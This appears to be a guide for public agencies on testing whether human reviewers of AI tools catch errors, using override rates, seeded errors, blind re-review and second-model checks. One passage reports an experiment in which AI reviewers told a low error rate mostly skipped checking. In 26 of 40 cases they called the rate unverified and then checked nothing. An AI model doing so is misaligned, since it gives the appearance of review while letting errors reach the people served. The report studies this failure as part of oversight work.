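If 5 percent of 10,000 outputs are wrong, there are 500 errors. Reviewers who change 0.5 percent of the outputs make 50 changes. Even if every change is right, they have caught a tenth of the errors. The same 50 changes look very different with a better or worse tool:

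| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors in 10,000 | Highest possible catch rate with 50 changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 50 | 100% |
| 1% | 100 | 50% |
| 5% | 500 | 10% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 2.5% |

A low override rate can result from an excellent tool with attentive reviewers or a poor tool with inattentive ones. To tell which, the agency needs its own estimate of the tool's error rate, though a rough one is enough. If a random sample of 400 outputs contains 20 errors, the true rate is probably between 3.3 and 7.6 percent. Reviewers who change 0.5 percent of outputs then catch at most about 15 percent of the errors, even at the low end of that range.

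The share of outputs that reviewers change limits how many errors they can be catching, but it doesn't show how many they catch. Reviewers who change 10 percent of outputs could be catching every error, or they could be catching none because they changed only outputs that were right.

Totals can also hide differences between reviewers. In Poland, 49.3 percent of advisers had changed at least one profile. There were on average 234 unemployed people per adviser in 2014. If every adviser had handled that many profiles and had the same chance of changing each one, about three quarters would have made at least one change. The comparison is crude because caseloads varied, but it suggests that some advisers overrode the tool occasionally and many never did. An agency should check each reviewer's override rate before drawing conclusions about reviewers as a group.

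### Time per case

The quickest test compares the time reviewers spend with the time a real check needs. To learn how long a real check takes, the office can time reviewers on cases with known answers, as it should when setting the quota, and look at the cases where they found the error. Suppose the fastest successful check took four minutes. One approval in 90 seconds may be an easy file, but if a third of all approvals take less than four minutes, the office should find out which files these are.

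The log should also record whether the reviewer opened the drawing. A long time on the screen may only mean that the reviewer left the file open over lunch, and reviewers who know they are being timed can learn to wait before they click.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, an essay on measuring the time AI saves, objects to judging such work by the clock alone. He imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft with two wrong figures in it. One checks it against the sources and takes 34 minutes, while the other likes the draft and is done in six. The second analyst looks far more productive until somebody uses the figures. Lijo proposes measuring time together with the errors left in the finished work, which an auditor should count without knowing how the work was done. If the faster method leaves more errors, the two measures give a break-even cost:

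Break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per case / extra errors per case

He applies this to an experiment that gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 did badly at it. Consultants without AI were right 84.5 percent of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting were right 60 percent of the time and took 26.2 minutes. They saved 11.5 minutes but made 24.5 more errors per hundred tasks, so the AI was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix. In a permit office, AI screening that saves four minutes per file but lets through two more wrong decisions per hundred breaks even if each takes 200 minutes to fix, and correcting an extension built half a metre too tall will take longer.

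Lijo also ran an experiment on checking, but with AI models as reviewers instead of people. They checked short financial briefs written by another model, 30 percent of which contained a planted wrong figure. Reviewers told the true error rate let no wrong figures through. When he told them that only 3 percent of briefs had an error, they looked up about seven fewer of the nine lines, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Telling them to treat the 3 percent rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 cases, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

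Every AI reviewer that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it, so in that experiment a log of lookups would have been almost as good as a test. A log wouldn't work as well for human reviewers, since Beck and colleagues' participants missed many errors with the right table in front of them. If the log shows that nobody opened a drawing, that is good evidence that it wasn't checked, but a record of someone opening it isn't good evidence that they checked it.

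### Seeded errors

The agency can measure the catch rate directly by placing known mistakes in the queue and counting how many the reviewers correct. Airports have done this for more than twenty years under the name threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, a knife or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener then gets a message that the item she reported was a test or, if she let the bag through, a message showing what she missed. Supervisors add up the results over weeks or months.

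The method has known weaknesses. Screeners may recognise a picture they have seen before, or one that looks pasted in. The library contains only threats that somebody thought of. An airport with easier pictures will get better scores. Planted pictures also make threats appear more often than they otherwise would. This may help screeners stay alert, but it means the score measures how well they perform when pictures are being planted.

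All of this carries over to permits and damage labels. The kind of error matters most. If an office had planted only swapped digits in Beck and colleagues' experiment, it would have reported a catch rate of 82 percent, and if it had planted only misapplied rules, 31 percent. Even Lijo's AI reviewers caught 89 percent of the figures that belonged to another company but only 44 to 67 percent of the other kinds, and he warns that planted errors can overstate detection. An agency can reduce these problems by running the test as follows:

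1. **Copy real mistakes.** Take the kinds of error from past appeals, field visits and re-reviews, and plant them in roughly the proportions in which they occur.
2. **Use cases with a known answer**, but not ones that reviewers have already seen in practice sessions.
3. **Include silence.** Remove the flag from a video segment with a known fracture, to test whoever samples the unflagged footage.
4. **Keep the seeds rare.** Fifty in a quarter's queue of 5,000 outputs add one percentage point to the error rate.
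5. **Block the exit.** The system must withdraw every seed before the output reaches a homeowner or a repair crew. A planted "no damage" label that ends up on the emergency map is a real error.
6. **Count only right corrections.** A change from one wrong label to another is a miss.

Because of Bainbridge's warning about trust, the agency should tell reviewers that it plants errors, but not where, and show them each result soon afterwards. Reviewers may well resent the agency if it uses the results to punish them.

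#### How many seeds

Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors. The catch rate is 60 percent, but another 50 seeds would probably give a somewhat different result. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the share caught, n the number of seeds and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence:

Interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Seeds caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
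| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 30 of 50 | 60% | 46% to 72% |
| 120 of 200 | 60% | 53% to 67% |
| 10 of 50 | 20% | 11% to 33% |

Fifty seeded errors are enough to expose a rubber stamp, because reviewers who catch only 10 of them almost certainly miss most errors. They are too few to distinguish a catch rate of 55 percent from one of 65, or to rank individual reviewers. If five reviewers get ten seeded errors each, one may catch eight and another five by luck alone, so the office should pool the results and judge the review process as a whole.

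### Blind re-review

Seeds measure how reviewers handle invented or copied mistakes. To learn about the mistakes the tool actually makes, a second person has to judge a random sample of finished cases without seeing the AI output or the first reviewer's decision. If she saw them, her agreement would mean little, as with the Portuguese summaries that were almost identical to the AI's drafts.

The agency then compares the tool's output, the first reviewer's decision and the blind judgement. Where they differ, a third person looks at the evidence and settles the answer. An invented sample of 400 permit files might come out like this:

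| | Tool was right | Tool was wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First reviewer left the output alone | 376 | 12 | 388 |
| First reviewer changed it | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 380 | 20 | 400 |

If all eight changes to wrong outputs were right, the catch rate is 8 out of 20, or 40 percent. The false correction rate is 4 out of 380, or about 1 percent. The override rate is 3 percent, which alone would be consistent with a catch rate as high as 60 percent. The 400 checks corrected eight errors but introduced four, reducing the total from 20 to 16.

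With only 20 errors, the interval for the catch rate runs from 22 to 61 percent. If the same office's reviewers had caught 30 of 50 seeded errors, the intervals would overlap and the difference could be due to chance, so the office can add the next quarter's sample before deciding whether the seeded errors were too easy. Re-reviewing 400 files at 12 minutes each takes 80 hours, so the office may prefer to do 100 a quarter and pool a year's results.

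A sample without any errors is also informative. If the true error rate is q, the chance that n random cases are all correct is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that remains plausible:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If 300 audited cases are all correct, the error rate is below about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. A single error among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6 percent, and with only 100 cases, all correct, the limit is about 3 percent. Lijo says that anyone who wants to claim a tool needs no review should first choose the error rate at which skipping review is acceptable, then audit a number of cases equal to 3 divided by that rate and find no errors. For a rate of half a percent, that means 600 cases.

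The calculation assumes that the second person never misses an error and that nothing changes between the sample and the decision. A vendor's update can change the system, so the count of error-free cases should restart at zero after each update. The cases must also be of the same kind, because three hundred correct decisions about garden sheds don't show that the system is reliable on fire escapes.

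The re-review should also allow for normal differences in professional judgement. Bridge inspectors who rate the same deck separately will often differ by a point, so counting every such difference as an error will make the tool and the reviewers look much worse than they are. The agency should decide beforehand how large a difference counts as an error.

Blind re-review would have missed Michigan's main problem, which was the instruction to average wages. A second investigator following the same instructions would have reached the same result as the first, and their agreement would have made the review appear to work. Someone outside the team, such as a lawyer or an engineer from another office, should therefore go through a few cases each year and check whether the rule itself is right.

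### What happened afterwards

Field visits, excavations and appeals can reveal errors that everyone in the office shares, as long as some of the visits go to randomly chosen houses and pipes that nobody flagged.

VioGén illustrates how hard outcomes can be to interpret. According to The Star, 8 percent of the women with a "negligible" score and 14 percent of those with a "low" one reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 homicides of women whom police had assessed, 55 had one of these two scores. (Sanz Gallardo writes 55 of 247, but 247 is the number of women killed after an assessment since 2007, not the number whose scores the judicial review covered.)

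The tool probably did separate higher from lower risk, although it missed most of the women who were killed. According to Eticas, the two lowest levels held 87 percent of active cases in 2021. If the scores had been unrelated to risk, roughly the same share of the homicides should have fallen there, but only 56 percent did. This comparison is loose because the homicides happened in different years. Neither figure measures how many of the 55 women a careful officer would have recognised as being in danger.

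Police protection also distorts the outcomes. If officers guard a woman with a high score and nothing happens to her, the score may still have been right. Similarly, a water main that the utility replaces because of its ranking will never burst, but this doesn't show that the ranking was a false alarm.

Appeals are no easier to interpret. The Polish system offered no appeal against a profile, so an absence of appeals would not have shown that the profiles were sound. In Michigan, administrative law judges reversed or modified 41 percent of the agency's decisions in the year to September 2016. A rate that high should have led someone to investigate, but it isn't the agency's error rate. It covers all kinds of cases, not just fraud, and people often brought facts to the hearing that the agency hadn't had.

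An agency should sort its reversals by reason, as Michigan eventually did, and check whether the reviewer could have known at the time that each decision was wrong. In 22.5 percent of the reversals in the interim count, the agency relied on information it got only after the original decision. Reviewers would have made the same decision in those cases however long they spent on the file. Errors that were visible in the file are failures of the review, errors in the rule are the responsibility of whoever wrote it, and missing information is a reason to ask for more before deciding.

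Outcomes also take years to emerge. The faulty findings began in 2013, and the agency finished reviewing them in August 2017. A court did not approve a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 claimants until January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). Some people had lost their homes by then. A blind re-review of a few hundred cases in the first months, by someone free to question the rule on wages, could have found the problem while it was still small.

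### A monitoring sheet

Each measure needs a warning level that the agency sets in advance, because a disappointing result is easy to explain away afterwards. The level also has to allow for chance. Suppose the office wants a catch rate of 70 percent and plants 50 errors a quarter. A team that meets this target will catch 35 on average, but if the office issues a warning at 34 or fewer, that team will trigger one in almost half of all quarters. If the level is 28 or fewer, the same team will trigger a warning about one quarter in forty, while a team that has slipped to 40 percent will trigger one nearly every quarter.

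A poor test result doesn't show what caused it. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that earlier research concentrated on the mental habits that make people rely too much on automated systems. She found that policy, organisation, professional factors and the technology itself also shaped how staff in the Polish job centres supervised the algorithm. An agency that gets a poor result should therefore look first at the reviewers' workload, screen and instructions.

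Someone who isn't responsible for clearing the backlog should keep the sheet and have the authority to order the response. The levels below are examples for a permit office or a damage-assessment team. Work where a miss could kill someone needs stricter levels.

| Measure | How often | Warning level | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approvals faster than the quickest successful check in the timed trial | Weekly | More than 10% | Lower the quota and re-review a sample of the fast approvals |
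| Approvals without opening the source | Weekly | Any high-stakes case | Return the case to a reviewer before anyone acts on it |
| Override rate, by reviewer and type of case | Monthly | The highest possible catch rate falls below the target, or the rate halves without a tool update | Run seeded errors and a blind re-review within a month |
| Seeded errors caught | 50 per quarter | 28 or fewer, for a target of 70% | Find out which kinds reviewers miss, then change the screen, training or workload and test again |
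| Errors left after review, from blind re-review | 100 random cases per quarter, pooled over a year | More than the agency has agreed to accept | Recheck similar past cases and consider suspending the tool for that type |
| Right outputs wrongly changed, from the same sample | Quarterly | As many as the errors corrected | Require evidence for each change, or stop reviewing that type case by case |
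| Field visits and excavations, including random ones | After each batch | Several errors with the same street, material or camera | Inspect the rest of that group |
| Successful appeals, by reason | Monthly | A cluster, or twice the usual share | Reopen similar cases, including those nobody appealed |
| The rules that reviewers apply | Yearly, by an outsider | Any rule that gives a wrong result in a real case | Correct the rule and every decision based on it |
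| Tool or prompt updates | Each time | Any change | Restart the count of clean audits and repeat the seeded test |

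## Choosing an alternative when case-by-case review does not work

Suppose the permit office has lowered its quota, changed its screen and retrained its examiners, and they still catch only 10 of 50 seeded errors. Ben Green, who has studied rules requiring human review, thinks the worst choice would be to keep the review because it reassures the public, since the problem would remain while everyone believed the agency had solved it.

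### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, though none of the seven defines it. Green argues that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. Police in London, for example, thought matches from a live facial recognition system were right about three times as often as they really were. US judges did override risk assessment tools, but often to detain defendants the tools had recommended for release.

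Green also objects that a promise of oversight makes a faulty tool easier to adopt and shifts the blame to junior staff. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green thinks an agency whose algorithm needs frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

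One proposal would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm for a high-stakes decision, the agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. It would test the oversight on laypeople first and then on practitioners. The agency's report would then need approval from the public or an elected body, much as surveillance technology in Cambridge, Massachusetts, needs approval from the city council.

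Green's claim about what people can do is too broad for infrastructure. Much of his evidence comes from courts and policing, where reviewers often have to predict what someone will do. An infrastructure examiner can look up a height on a drawing. Green also acknowledges that staff at the Allegheny County hotline overrode many wrong scores, and Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that a person improves accuracy when she is better than the tool at the task.

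None of this justifies an untested review, so his demand for evidence still applies. Public approval is harder to fit into disaster work. A county can't hold a consultation between a hurricane's landfall and the first drone flight, so it would have to get approval before the storm season.

### The case for a hearing

Crootof and colleagues agree that people in the loop are often ineffective, but some of the roles they list have little to do with accuracy, such as slowing down an automated process or protecting the dignity of those affected. On dignity, they find it more persuasive that a person can consider someone's circumstances or let him contest the decision than that a human decision is more respectful simply because a human made it. An official who only clicks "approve" does neither of these things, so this argument supports giving people a hearing more than it supports requiring an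 official to sign off.

US law can protect the right to a hearing even when the hearing would not have changed the result. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that students suspended without due process could recover up to one dollar even if they had deserved the suspensions, because the right to a fair procedure "does not depend upon the merits of a claimant's substantive assertions". They had to prove actual harm to recover more. The right covers only protected interests, such as property, so it is more likely to apply to a demolition order than to a discretionary grant. The court didn't consider whether a machine could conduct the hearing.

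The legal scholar Aziz Huq would rather improve the machines than require human decisions. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he sees no reason to prefer human errors to machine errors unless machine errors are harder to fix, though he concedes that algorithms may do worse than people at some decisions. His argument is a good reply to people who want a human decision because they think it is more accurate, but a weaker one to an owner who wants to be heard before the city demolishes her house.

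An agency can't offer everyone a hearing on every decision. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes three considerations for judging whether a rule treats someone fairly: how far it takes account of the individual, how uncertain it is and how much harm it could do. A demolition order based on an aerial damage label does badly on all three. A pothole's place in the repair queue affects people far less, so a complaints line is probably enough.

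### When there are not enough staff

Other critics object to the resources that human review requires. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October that keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas would let AI agents (software that carries out tasks by itself) do the work and report back. The agency would give them minimal privileges and monitor its networks and tools continuously.

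Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, defended human review at the same event. He compared using AI to giving a gun to a child and said that "you are still responsible for the consequences."

Both men were talking mainly about computer security, and Rojas's safeguards make sense there, because an agent that can only read a database can do only limited damage. But software can wrongly refuse a repair claim without unusual privileges, and anyone monitoring the network would see normal activity. To find the error, the agency has to check the decisions themselves. Phogat is right that the agency remains responsible, but its reviewers still have the same limited time.

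The best argument for Rojas's position is that an agency without reviewers should admit it instead of promising a check that won't happen. An agency could also try to make each review faster. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cites the relevant evidence for people reviewing court cases. The assistant reduced review time by 24 to 34 percent and raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. Similar savings might let a permit team keep up after losing a quarter of its hours, but not after losing half.

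Such gains may not last. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which people relied more over time on tools that gave them direct answers and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. An agency that gives its reviewers an assistant should repeat the seeded test after several months.

### Using the tool only to set priorities

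An agency can use the tool to rank cases for review and leave every decision to a person. This suits damage maps and the search for lead pipes, as long as someone eventually reviews every case on the list. A utility that inspects 500 of its 10,000 pipes a year needs 20 years to reach the last one, so ranking a pipe low is in effect a decision to leave it alone. The utility could reserve 50 of the 500 inspections for pipes drawn at random from the lower ranks.

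The inspector should get the list of addresses without their risk scores. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight than other considerations. A bridge inspector who knows that the software has flagged corrosion might similarly pay less attention to the bearings.

### Automating within limits

If reviewers introduce more errors than they correct, the agency will get better results without them. Green would rely mainly on the algorithm when it has proved trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. He adds that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse.

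Suppose, with invented figures, that a county receives 5,000 claims a year for emergency repairs costing up to $1,000. Software approves the clear cases and sends the rest to an official, so it never refuses anyone. Even if it approved all 5,000 and 2 percent of the approvals were wrong, the county would lose at most $100,000. Reviewing every claim for 15 minutes would cost $75,000 at $60 an hour, and reviewers who caught 40 percent of the errors would save at most $40,000. Auditing 600 random claims would cost $9,000 and show whether the error rate was rising. The county should also cap how much the software can pay out in a day, so that a fault can't empty the fund overnight.

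The law may rule out replacing case-by-case review with audits, as Canada's federal directive does at its two highest impact levels. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the directive may also cover AI agents. An audit of other people's claims also gives a homeowner no voice or recourse. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites research that traces much of a procedure's value to giving people both.

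### Acting at once when delay is the danger

Some hazards develop faster than anyone can review them, and OMB accepts that a safety mechanism may then have to act without approval. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI in software development and security, recommends making an action automatic within set bounds if a competent reviewer needs more time than the situation allows. An agency can measure both the time a reviewer needs and the time available in a drill.

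Engineers should choose an automatic action that does little harm if the alarm is false. Closing an underpass for ten minutes because a sensor reports flooding usually qualifies. Shutting a water main may not, because it could leave a fire crew without water.

Operators also need to know what the system does and how to stop it. Crootof and colleagues describe the two Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The aircraft's automated flight-control system had a design flaw, and the pilots' training materials lacked adequate information about it. A traffic centre should therefore rehearse switching off the automatic closure and review every activation afterwards.

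### Appeals, and who will not use them

Green doubts that appeals protect many people, because they leave it to someone whom a decision has already harmed to ask for a review. Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on who asks:

Share of wrongful refusals corrected = share of wrongly refused people who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed

If 30 percent of wrongly refused homeowners appeal and 80 percent of them succeed, appeals correct 24 percent of the wrongful refusals of homeowners. If only 10 percent of wrongly refused tenants appeal, with the same success rate, appeals correct 8 percent of theirs. These numbers are invented, but an agency can estimate its own by re-reviewing a random sample of refusals and checking who appealed.

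Before the agency relies on appeals, it should list who will not use them. The list should include people who benefited from a mistake, people who depend on a pipe or bridge that wrongly passed inspection, and anyone who never received the letter, didn't understand it, or lacks the time, internet access or confidence to object.

Appeals can add errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong?* gives the hypothetical example of wealthy parents who challenge their children's deserved low grades and persuade a fallible official to raise them. The essay concludes that review should also cover the tool's overall performance.

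OMB tells federal agencies to avoid unnecessarily burdening people who appeal, and lets them extend an existing appeals process to decisions made with AI. A county could accept appeals by telephone, postpone a demolition until after the hearing, and call a random sample of the people who did not appeal. If the county finds many wrongful refusals through those calls, the appeals process is failing, even if it treats the people who use it fairly.

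### Asking a second AI model

A second AI model costs much less than a second person. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how much a second model adds. The study used 30 pieces of AI-written work, including computer code and technical tutorials, each with five planted errors. The model that had written the work and three models from other developers reviewed it in 900 sessions.

Two reviews by the original model, each in a new session, found 64 of the 150 planted errors. One review by the original model and one by a top model from another developer found 85. The improvement may have come from the top model being better rather than from its being different, because two reviews by the top model did almost as well as the mixed pair. A cheaper model was no better at checking than the original. For each model in the mixed pair, only about three in ten findings matched a planted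 error. A person would have had to sort through the rest, some of which may have been real faults.

Software matched the findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked the matching by hand. The models date from early 2026, so newer ones may well find more errors. But they would still have to miss different errors to be useful as a pair. The two models in Song's mixed pair had 65 missed errors in common. They would have had about 54 in common if their misses had been independent, given how many errors each found alone.

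Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false statements that two models both accept:

Both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false statements that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent. Suppose two models check 1,000 wrong figures from permit applications, and one accepts 10 percent of them and the other 5 percent. If their errors are independent, 5 wrong figures get past both. If the correlation is 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' answers, 21 get past both. In the worst case, the weaker model accepts every wrong figure that the better one accepts, so 50 get past both, the same number as with the better model alone.

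Buying the second model from another company may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, using two methods that read a model's verdict from its internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the other method, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

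*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more of their errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of AI judge and found that the two tended to be wrong on the same cases, so using one after the other helped little.

Different evidence is likely to help more than a different model. Two models given the same aerial image of a roof will both miss water in the living room, but an inspector or the owner's photographs can reveal it. A second model is most useful for errors that can be checked against a source, such as a miscopied figure or a reference that doesn't exist. The agency should plant such errors to find out how many of the first model's mistakes the second one catches.

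Gorbett and colleagues also offer a simple check that doesn't require known answers. The agency asks each model whether a building is taller than 8 metres and, separately, whether it is 8 metres or less. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The check can't detect errors when both models consistently give the same wrong answer, so the agency still needs to audit a random sample of the cases on which they agree.

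### Doing without the tool

Green would leave a decision entirely to people if it requires a lot of discretion and the algorithm isn't trustworthy. An agency should also stop using a tool if it can't measure the tool's errors, for example because the vendor won't allow independent tests. Without that measurement, the agency can't tell whether any of the other safeguards are enough.

An agency that goes back to human decisions will still get some of them wrong. The bridge inspectors at Purdue missed about a third of the cracks in painted steel, and Flint dug many more holes for each hazardous pipe after it dropped its model. The agency should therefore compare the tool with its own staff working alone before it chooses an alternative. It can also improve the old process, as Green points out. A permit office might simplify a rule that examiners often misapply, or buy software that finds the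 right drawing without recommending a decision.

### From test results to a choice

The choice depends on how the review fails, so the agency needs more than the catch rate and the false correction rate. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes also counting the unclear cases that a reviewer refers to someone else. Many such cases may mean that the rules are unclear, and changing the reviewer or the software will not fix that.

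The agency should also run the seeded test twice, once at the normal pace and once with as much time as reviewers want. If reviewers catch 20 percent of errors at the normal pace and 70 percent with more time, they can do the job but have too many cases. If they catch 20 percent both times, extra staff won't help much, and the agency needs better evidence, better-qualified reviewers or one of the alternatives.

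More than one row of the table may apply to the same tool. If the law requires an official or engineer to make a decision, or gives someone a right to a hearing, the agency must comply regardless of the test results.

| Test result | Option | Safeguard to keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewers catch most errors, but only when they have enough time | Review fewer cases, chosen by risk | A random sample of the rest |
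| Reviewers catch few errors even with enough time, but someone will soon inspect every case in person | Use the tool only to set priorities | Random early visits to low-ranked cases |
| Reviewers add at least as many errors as they correct, and the tool alone is accurate enough | Automate within limits | Random audits, a cap on losses, and a person to decide refusals |
| A careful check takes longer than the hazard allows | Let the system act at once within set bounds | A manual stop, and a review of every activation |
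| Most remaining errors involve facts that only the affected person knows | Strengthen appeals | Calls to a random sample of people who did not appeal |
| A second model catches seeded errors that reviewers miss, and a source can settle them | Add the second model, and send disagreements to a person | Random audits of cases where the models agree |
| Too many serious errors remain under every option, or the agency cannot measure them | Stop using the tool for that decision | Regular tests of how well staff do without it |
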